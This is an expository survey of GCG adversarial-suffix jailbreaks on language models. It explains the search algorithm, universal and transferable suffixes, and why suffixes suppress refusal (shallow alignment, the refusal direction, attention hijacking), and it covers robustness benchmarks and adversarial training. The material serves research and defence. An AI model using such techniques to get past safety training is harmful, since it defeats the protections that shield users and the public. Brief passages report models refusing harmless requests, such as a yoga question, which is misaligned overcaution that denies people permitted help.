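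If the estimates were exact, a shortlist of one token per position would be enough. Li, Guo and colleagues make this point in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* and argue that inaccurate gradients limit GCG. By changing how the search obtains its gradients, they increased the share of suffixes that made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target phrase from 54% to 87%. Better estimates help, but the search can still work with poor ones because it uses the exact loss to make the final choice. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces GCG's backward pass with a quick prediction of the gradient and keeps the rest of the step the same.

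### The size of a real search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, shortlists of 256 tokens per position, batches of 512 suffixes, and 500 steps. Llama models of the time had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so at each step there were about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The gradient reduced these to 5,120, and the search tested roughly a tenth of them. Over the whole run, it calculated the exact loss

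$$512\times 500=256{,}000$$

times. This is 200 times the largest number of candidates per example in Howe and colleagues' classification tests, which is worth remembering when comparing results from "GCG" in different studies. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an informal account of their work, Zou and colleagues mention about 200 candidates per update, but the published results come from batches of 512.

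Testing every swap at every step would take about 320 million evaluations. Zou and colleagues found that such exhaustive searches usually work well but require far too much computation. The gradient makes the search practical by reducing the number of forward passes, which account for most of the computation.

Adjusting the embeddings directly, as attacks on images adjust pixels, is simpler than searching over tokens, but the resulting points usually lie between the embeddings of real tokens, so an attacker can't type any text that produces them. Zou and colleagues found such points very easy to find. Methods that adjust continuous values and then convert them into tokens lose much of their progress in the conversion. Two such methods, PEZ and GBDA, elicited none of the exact strings in Zou and colleagues' tests.

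### One suffix for many prompts

For a universal suffix, the search appends the same string to several prompts, each with its own target phrase. One target might be "Sure, here is a short poem about a teapot" and another "Sure, here is a short poem about the sea". If $x^{(j)}$ is prompt number $j$ and $s$ is the suffix, the search looks for the $s$ that minimises the total

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)},s\big)$$

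The program also adds up the gradients, so each position in the suffix has one shortlist for all $m$ prompts. Before adding them, it scales each prompt's gradient to the same length. Otherwise a prompt with a very steep gradient could fill the shortlists with tokens that suit only that prompt. The program does not scale the exact losses it uses to pick the winner.

The search begins with a single prompt and adds another only when the suffix succeeds on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues obtained better suffixes this way than by using all 25 prompts from the beginning. One plausible reason is that the tokens that work best early on differ between prompts, so optimising for all the prompts at once makes little progress on any.

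Universal searches take a lot of compute. Once all 25 prompts are in use, each step tests a batch of 512 suffixes on every prompt, which requires 12,800 evaluations. 500 steps at that rate would require 6.4 million, but the real number is lower because the early steps use fewer prompts.

The search can add up losses from several models in the same way. This is straightforward if the models share a tokenizer, because each entry in the gradient then refers to the same token for every model. Zou and colleagues did this to find suffixes that would also work on other models. They ran some searches on two sizes of Vicuna, and one on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models.

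The lowest total does not always belong to the most useful suffix. Suppose that a search has three prompts and must choose between two suffixes:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Suffix B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The search keeps suffix A, which gives the third target phrase a probability of only 0.10. Suffix B gives it 0.37 and might succeed on all three prompts. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei et al., 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of minimizing the total loss. A prompt's loss rarely reaches zero even after the attack succeeds on it, so the search can keep lowering the loss on easy prompts without making progress on hard ones.

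### AdvBench and the results from 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, such as threats, insults and false claims, and 500 harmful requests on similar themes, called behaviours. The strings average 16 tokens in length, and the model has to produce each one exactly. A person sometimes has to judge whether a response to a behaviour counts as a success.

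A language model wrote most of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 requests themselves, then repeatedly showed five of these, chosen at random, to a version of Vicuna without safety training and asked it for ten more. This quickly produced a large collection, though later researchers have criticised it for repetition and other flaws.

The researchers ran three kinds of test on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They searched for a separate input to produce each of 100 exact strings, a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, and one universal suffix. The first test shows how far the search can control the model's output, but it does not involve a suffix in the usual sense, because the 20 searched tokens were the user's entire message.

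| Model and method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each request | Universal suffix, 25 requests used in the search | Universal suffix, 100 other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt, an older search method, depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On Vicuna, each method found a universal suffix that worked on 98% of new requests. GCG did better when the model had to output an exact string, where every token has to be right, and when the target was Llama-2, which was much harder to attack. On Llama-2, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%.

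Both methods used shortlists of 256 tokens and batches of 512, which Zou and colleagues present as an equal amount of computation. But GCG's batches may have been more varied. AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, so a random batch of 512 from a shortlist of 256 has to contain repeats. On average it would hold about 221 different suffixes, while a GCG batch, drawn from 5,120 possible swaps, would hold about 487. If the researchers applied the settings literally, part of GCG's advantage came from testing more than twice as many different suffixes with the same amount of computation. That is still an advantage of using all positions, but AutoPrompt would have wasted less computation with a smaller batch or a longer shortlist.

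The universal suffix for Llama-2 also did better than the separate ones. It succeeded on 84% of requests not used to find it, compared with 56% for suffixes made for each request. This is surprising because a separate suffix only has to work on one prompt. Adding gradients from many prompts may cancel some of their errors, or adding the prompts gradually may steer the search away from strings that produce only the right opening. The results fit either explanation. The universal figures also come from a single suffix for each model and method, and another run might have found a better or worse one.

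The effect was large despite these uncertainties. In Meade and colleagues' tests, both models rarely complied with AdvBench requests without a suffix, so very little of GCG's success can come from requests they would have answered anyway. Newer models replaced both long ago, but Llama-2-7B-Chat remains a common test model, and Xu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both used it in 2026.

### What later methods change

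Later methods keep the basic step and change one or more of its parts. Some change the loss. Xu and colleagues, for example, make it also reflect what the model writes after the opening, while Xiao and colleagues give more weight to difficult prompts. Others change how candidates are chosen, for instance by ranking tokens differently. A third group changes the starting point. Liu and colleagues begin with a suffix from an earlier search instead of an arbitrary string. The rest change how gradients are used. Li and colleagues try to make them more accurate, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tries to reduce the computation they require.

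### When text turns back into different tokens

GCG searches over tokens, but a chat service accepts text and splits it into tokens again, and the new tokens may differ from the ones GCG selected. For example, a search might place the tokens "any" and "thing" next to each other, and the tokenizer may encode the resulting text, "anything", as one token. A 20-token suffix would then reach the model as 19 tokens, an input the search never tested, and its loss may be quite different. The "anything" example comes from *ReTokSync* (2026), a method for hiding messages in a model's choice of tokens, where the same problem can corrupt the hidden message.

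Some sequences of tokens are therefore unreachable, because no text produces them. A program can catch many of these by converting each candidate to text and back and discarding it if the tokens change. Zou and colleagues' program and several later ones do this for the suffix alone. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of tools for testing robustness, also checks where the suffix meets the text around it. For example, a request might end with "a short poem about tea" and the suffix might begin with "pot", with no space between them. The suffix passes the check by itself, but in the full prompt the tokenizer may read "teapot", which changes the request as well as the suffix. The software avoids this by converting the whole conversation at once, including the chat template's markers.

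In 3,000 GCG runs, this check caught 2% more unreachable sequences than the existing checks. Because a run goes through many candidates, the problem still affected 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the existing checks were unreachable.

The error can distort a success rate in either direction. If the tester feeds tokens straight into the model, an unreachable suffix may count as a success that no user could reproduce by typing. If the tester sends text, the same suffix may fail, making the model look more robust than it is. Correcting this and several related faults, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-message markers, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack method. The published figures combine the corrections, so the effect of unreachable suffixes alone could be much smaller.

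## Why the suffix changes the model's answer

A suffix must affect the computation that turns the prompt into a reply, because it leaves the request and the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have looked for its effects in the first words of the reply and in the model's internal activity just before it starts writing.

### The first few words of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). They argue that safety training works mostly by making such openings likely and changes little of what the model would write after a different opening.

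Testers can measure how the opening of a reply affects the rest by prefilling, which means writing the first few tokens of the reply and having the model continue from there. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the test instructions. When its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85% to 1%. In ordinary text, people who open with such an apology rarely go on to help, and a base model has already learned that pattern. Developers can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin with a refusal.

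Qi and colleagues also compared the chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers prepared in advance. The two versions assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones to the rest. Ordinary training includes few examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write example conversations rarely include them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from its own replies, and its replies to harmful requests soon almost always start with a refusal.

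The weakness is easy to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ after its first token, $h_1$:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_{\text{rest}}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. A suffix that brings the first factor back to 0.5 undoes the whole improvement. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the first token of the target phrase is the hardest part of a GCG search.

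Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57% of the time with 40 tokens. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 harmful instructions, with replies that often began a harmful answer and switched to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. Afterwards, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time at every length they tried. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 instructions.

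This is causal evidence that shallow refusal helps suffixes succeed. But the refusal came immediately in about half of the training examples, so some of the gain may come from additional training on ordinary refusals. GCG also kept about half of its success on the 330 instructions, while prefilling kept almost none, so a suffix seems to do more than supply the opening of an answer.

Newer training methods can make unsafe tokens less likely further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this reduction at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, its staged method produced 2.7 times the average reduction of a standard method.

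### A direction for refusal

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. A direction is a particular mixture of these numbers. If each token had only two numbers, a direction could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper.

Take the shop assistant that declines to write poems. Suppose that the activations at the last token of the prompt average $(4, 3)$ for requests it declines and $(1, -1)$ for requests it answers. The arrow from the second point to the first is $(3, 4)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction $r=(0.6, 0.8)$. If the teapot request has activations $(4, 2)$, its position along this direction is

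$$0.6\times 4+0.8\times 2=4$$

The average declined request is at 4.8 and the average answered request at −0.2, so the teapot request looks like one that the assistant will decline. To erase the direction from an activation $a$, we subtract the part that lies along it:

$$a' = a-(a\cdot r)\,r$$

For the teapot request, this leaves $(1.6, -1.2)$. Its position along $r$ is now 0, and its position at right angles to $r$ has not changed.

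Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Erasing it at all layers and tokens largely stopped the models from refusing 100 new harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because these experiments changed the activations directly, they show that the direction affects refusal and does not merely accompany it.

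"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines one adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The experiment ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length each time. With no suffix or a random one, the activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like those for harmless instructions. The random suffixes show that adding any text of that length isn't enough to cause the change, but a single suffix on a single model is a narrow basis for a general claim.

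Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions for these categories differ, but adding any of them has a similar effect on how much the model refuses. Erasing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place.

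### How the suffix reaches the end of the prompt

Information moves between tokens only through a mechanism called attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token. Compared with a random suffix, the adversarial suffix shifted much of these heads' weight from the instruction to the suffix.

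In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a much larger scale, mainly with the model Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes, such as its direct influence on the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made attacks fail.

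Blocking this route also stops the model from beginning with "Sure", which might have been the only reason the attacks failed. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a complete affirmative opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking the route still defeated more than 60% of the attacks. This agrees with the evidence from deeper safety training that a suffix does more than produce the opening.

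They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks. The two attacks in each pair used the same instruction, but one had succeeded and the other had failed. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the failed attack succeeded in most cases. Information at these tokens is therefore necessary for nearly all the attacks and sufficient for most. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply carry a much clearer internal signal of harmfulness than the tokens of the reply itself.

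To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last template token, and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix. The score is

$$D_{\text{suffix}}=\frac{y_{\text{suffix}}\cdot y}{y\cdot y}$$

If the total is $(3, 4)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, 3)$, the suffix scores $21/25$, or 0.84. The rest of the prompt contributes $(0, 1)$ and scores 0.16. The scores for all parts of the prompt always add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of added text, which included random strings, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, GCG suffixes accounted for almost the whole output, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call "hijacking".

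They then tried to prevent it by weakening some of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens while the model ran. They reduced the 1% with the largest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This needs no training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins. The table shows the effect on about 1,500 GCG prompts per model and on two tests of general usefulness: AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

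| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% to 63.4% | 56.7% to 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% to 34.2% | 57.5% to 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% to 52.7% | 67.3% to 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, while neither measure of usefulness fell by more than about two points. This supports the causal claim, because the intervention weakens the route and changes little else. It also shows that ordinary prompts depend much less on these few strong contributions than attacks do.

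### Away from refusal and sideways

A suffix can move an activation along the refusal direction $r$ or at right angles to it. Suppose a suffix moves the teapot request's activation from $(4, 2)$ to $(3, -1)$. Its position along $r$ falls from 4 to 1, so the suffix pushes it 3 away from refusal. It also moves 1 at right angles to $r$.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) measured both movements on each of four models for 10,000 GCG suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. The study tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 results per model. It then used logistic regression to estimate how each measure relates to success.

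Each coefficient in the table is for an increase of one standard deviation in a measure. A coefficient of 1.06 means the odds of success are 2.9 times as high, and 3.61 means 37 times. "Alone" means the regression used one measure, and "together" means it used all of them.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
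| Push away from refusal, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways movement, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Sideways movement, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Request's own position along the refusal direction, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |

A larger push is associated with more success on every model. Sideways movement is also associated with success when considered alone, but its coefficient shrinks once the regression includes the push, and turns negative on two models. Suffixes that move activations far in one direction probably tend to move them far in the other too. Requests further along the refusal direction were harder to attack on three of the models. For Llama 3.2, this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

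These are correlations, and the strongest is not very surprising. Ball and colleagues measure the push at the end of the instruction, just before the model replies. By then the activations may already contain much of the decision about whether to refuse, so a large push may partly be a sign that the attack has worked.

Their interventions test the idea more directly, and the effects are small. They had a model rephrase each request ten times and found that versions further along the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. With the best of six settings, success on 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Favouring sideways movement raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. Strong settings of either kind made the attack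 worse. Four of the six settings for the push beat the ordinary loss, so luck is a less likely explanation. The sideways result comes from only 100 suffixes per setting, so it is much weaker evidence.

### Suffixes that carry a style

A suffix that looks like nonsense to people may still carry meaning for the model. In *Unleashing the Unseen* (first titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*), Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for suffixes that would make a model answer in a certain style. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model rewrite the answers as poems or as numbered points. They then searched for one suffix for each style, using no harmful text.

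On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both suffixes produced the intended style in about 87% of answers to new harmless prompts. But when Zhao and colleagues added them to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the numbered-points suffix succeeded on 67.8% and the poem suffix on none. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the rates were 88.3% and 66.8%. Meade and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with no AdvBench requests without a suffix, so the numbered-points suffix probably accounts for almost all of the 67.8%.

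The first few words of the answer don't seem to fully explain why the numbered-list suffix works. A numbered list leaves little room for "I cannot", but a poem also begins differently from a standard refusal, and the poem suffix had no effect on Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final internal state for the whole prompt with its states for the suffix alone and the request alone, using versions of the suffixes made of continuous values instead of real tokens. For numbered points, the state for the whole prompt resembled the state for the suffix (a correlation of 0.78), while for poems it resembled the state for the harmful request (0.95). A style suffix therefore seems to defeat refusal only if its influence outweighs the request's.

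They also tried the reverse, using harmful prompts and answers to find suffixes, then adding those suffixes to harmless prompts. Some suffixes gave the answers a recognisable style, such as being full of basic programming or repeated phrases, while others had no visible effect on style. The results support the claim that adversarial suffixes can carry such features, but do not show how many do.

### Why some suffixes work on many prompts

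Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, each from a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A search on a single request can therefore produce a fairly universal suffix by accident.

The same suffix can probably work on many harmful requests because it affects parts of the computation that different prompts share. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, and the model uses a similar refusal direction for many kinds of harmful request. If the suffix supplies most of the information that reaches the template tokens, the wording of the request has little influence on whether the model refuses. The model can still answer the particular request because the tokens it writes can draw on the instruction directly.

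Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the dominance scores of 350 suffixes with the share of instructions on which each suffix worked. In the layer with the clearest relationship, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and many suffixes don't fit the pattern. But the correlation also appeared when they measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance is not simply a by-product of a successful attack.

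In a follow-up experiment, changing the search to favour suffixes that receive more attention from the template tokens raised the average share of instructions on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen 2.5 the share rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, which is within the margin of error. Attention therefore seems to be a cause of universality in two of the three models.

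Ball and colleagues' results explain why even a strong suffix fails on some requests. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a prompt lies above 1.5 on the refusal direction. A suffix that lowers this value by 3 would move a request from 4 to 1, and the model would answer it. The same suffix would move another request from 6 to 3, and the model would still refuse. The topic of a request would matter only because it affects where the request starts. Real models don't follow such an exact rule, but on each of the four models, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and worked on others.

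Different suffixes also activate some of the same features inside a model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to list the most active features for each text. It measures the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The average overlap was 0.36 between suffixes found on different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. For two lists of 100 features, these averages would mean about 53 and 17 shared features. This correlation doesn't show that the shared features cause the attacks to succeed.

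In one test in *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that suffixes with a higher final loss worked better on new prompts. They took 15 suffixes from searches on five models and tried each on Mistral-7B with 29 requests it was not made for. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. They suggest that a long search fits the suffix too closely to its original prompt.

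The difference is large, but it is based on very few suffixes. The overall success rate was 51.3%, which implies that only three of the 15 were in the high-loss group. One of these worked on 93.1% of the requests, so the other two must have averaged about 60%. The losses also come from different source models, some of which are harder to attack than others, so a loss of 1.5 does not always mean the same thing.

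A second test in the same paper avoids this problem, and its results weakly suggest the opposite. Wertheizer and colleagues ran searches on Mistral-7B for between 10 and 500 steps and tried the suffixes on eight other requests. As the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, successes rose from 24 to 29 out of 80 (30.0% to 36.2%), so more searching either helped a little or made no difference. The 30% success rate after ten steps is surprisingly high, because GCG can replace at most ten tokens in that time, but part of it may reflect how often Mistral-7B complies without any suffix.

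Mistral-7B was also an exception. Suffixes made for one request worked on others less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen-1.5-14B. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that weak safety training causes universality. That is too strong as a general rule, since Zou and colleagues' universal suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on nearly all new requests. Safety training may limit accidental universality without preventing a deliberate search from finding a universal suffix.

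### How the explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe stages of one process. The template tokens take in more information from the suffix and less from the request, their activations move away from refusal, and a compliant opening becomes likely. The model then tends to keep complying. The idea that suffixes carry features is compatible with this process because it concerns what information the suffix supplies.

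Experiments support most of these steps separately. Blocking attention to the suffix defeats the attack, and changing the opening of the reply changes the rest. Arditi and colleagues show in separate experiments that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction and that erasing this direction stops refusal. It is less certain that the suffix stops refusal by suppressing the direction. A more direct test would be to restore the direction while the suffix is present and check whether the model refuses again.

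Results in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" suggest that suppressing the refusal direction is not the whole explanation. On three sizes of Llama-2 with the default system message, removing the direction from the model's weights produced harmful answers to 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% of requests. GCG suffixes made for each request succeeded on 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0%. If suffixes worked only by suppressing the direction, removing it should work about as well, as it did on two Qwen models. Without the system message, removal succeeded on 61% to 80% of requests to the Llama-2 models, so the system message may trigger a form of refusal that this direction does not capture.

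Refusing a request and recognising it as harmful also seem to be separate. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that adding a suffix did little to change a model's representation of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and tests them with jailbreaks other than suffixes. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal direction while the model read the prompt but left the harmfulness direction active. Both directions were strongly active once the model was writing its harmful reply, but by then it was too late for the model to switch to refusing. If suffixes work the same way, a model may still recognise a request as harmful while answering it.

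## Using suffix attacks to measure robustness

Researchers were using GCG to measure robustness before anyone had explained how its suffixes work. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the attacks that ten earlier papers had tested. GCG appears in six of the ten, and no other method appears in more than three.

### Why GCG became a baseline

GCG leaves the request intact, so a tester can compare the model's responses to the same request with and without the suffix. Because a program runs the search, the result depends less on the attacker's skill. The tester sets the number of steps and candidates, and can raise them to look for weaknesses that a shorter search missed. The same program works on any model whose weights are available, however it was trained.

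The main drawback is computing time. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters. Finding a separate suffix for each of 200 requests would take about 67 hours per model, so testers have a reason to use fewer steps, requests or repeat runs.

A success tells the tester more than a failure does. When a suffix makes the model comply, anyone can send the prompt again and confirm the weakness. When the search fails, a working suffix may still exist, as in the test cases where Carlini and colleagues knew of a working input that the best search methods of the time could not find. If the judge makes no mistakes, then

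$$\text{share of requests with a suffix found}\;\le\;\text{share of requests for which some suffix works}$$

Attack success rates on the same model can vary widely between attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested several attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same 100 requests and the same judge. GCG succeeded on 3% of the requests, while an attack that combined a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search succeeded on 90%.

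### HarmBench

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours with a fixed procedure for testing them. Of these, 200 are self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 come with a passage of context, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 involve an image. Developers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours and must keep the other 410 for the final test.

The attack first turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The model then writes up to 512 tokens in reply to each, always choosing the most probable token. Finally, a trained classifier classifies each reply by whether it shows the behaviour or a clear attempt at it. A flawed attempt still counts, because otherwise an incompetent model could look safe. For copyrighted text, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected passage.

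Mazeika and colleagues used this procedure to compare 18 attacks on 33 models. They ran GCG in three forms: a separate suffix for each request, one suffix for many requests, and one suffix found using four Llama 2 and Vicuna models together. The table gives the success rates for the 200 self-contained requests.

| Model | No suffix | Separate suffixes | One suffix for many requests | One suffix found on four models |
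|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

With separate suffixes, GCG succeeded about 90% of the time on both Vicuna and Zephyr, but it raised the rate by 68.5 percentage points on Vicuna and only 7.5 on Zephyr. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix. The suffix found on four other models made Zephyr comply slightly less often.

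The last row shows a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continually updates their suffixes against the model while it trains. The model learns to make each target phrase less likely and a refusal more likely. After this training, GCG almost never succeeded, but TAP, in which one language model keeps rewording a request to another, still succeeded on 76.5% of the same requests. On the requests with a passage of context, the R2D2 model complied 48% of the time without a suffix and 21% with one. The model had probably learned to treat a strange ending as a reason to refuse, which lowers its score on a suffix test without making it safe against ordinary wording.

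HarmBench remains in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, because researchers can develop attacks and defences together under the same conditions.

### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench is smaller and puts more weight on repeatability. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Chao and colleagues publish the attack prompts along with the model's responses, so other researchers can check a claimed success without repeating the search. They also fix the system messages, the chat templates and the judge, and keep a public leaderboard. They leave the attack code open because they expect attackers to adapt it to each defence.

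Each harmful behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a fake charity's business model is a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of Llama-2's resistance to attack may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse requests on these topics.

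Chao and colleagues measured a 3% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, far below the 34.5% on HarmBench. GCG reached 80% on Vicuna-13B, so the search was evidently working. They attributed the low figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but they found fairly similar success rates for requests from different sources, which makes harder requests a less convincing explanation. They also cut each response off at 150 tokens, compared with 512 in HarmBench, which may have removed some of the harmful content before the judge evaluated it.

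### Attack compute, model size and adversarial training

A success rate on either benchmark describes one model under one attack budget. Howe and colleagues varied model size, the attacker's computation and the amount of adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it). They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

The six classification tasks covered spam emails, film reviews, the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies, password matching and word length. Pythia models did all six, and Qwen2.5 models did the first four. Small and large models did about equally well on most of these tasks before the attack, which makes it easier to separate robustness from ability. In the one generative task, Qwen2.5's chat versions received harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a collection that also provides instructions for grading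 answers. GPT-4o judged whether the models had answered the questions.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. In the generative task, larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, because larger models learn more from each training example. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within a family of models.

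The success rate rose smoothly as the attack used more computation, whether or not the model had received adversarial training. A test at a single compute budget gives only one point on this curve, so a model that looks safe at that budget may look much weaker after a search ten times as long.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and later rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

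Training against GCG suffixes also protected models from BEAST, a different method of searching for suffixes. The position of the adversarial string mattered more than the search method. Larger spam classifiers kept most of their protection when the string came 90% of the way through an email, while smaller ones kept less. No model reliably kept its protection when the string came at the very beginning, although this result comes from a single run. A model that does well on a suffix test may therefore still be vulnerable to the same kind of string elsewhere in the prompt.

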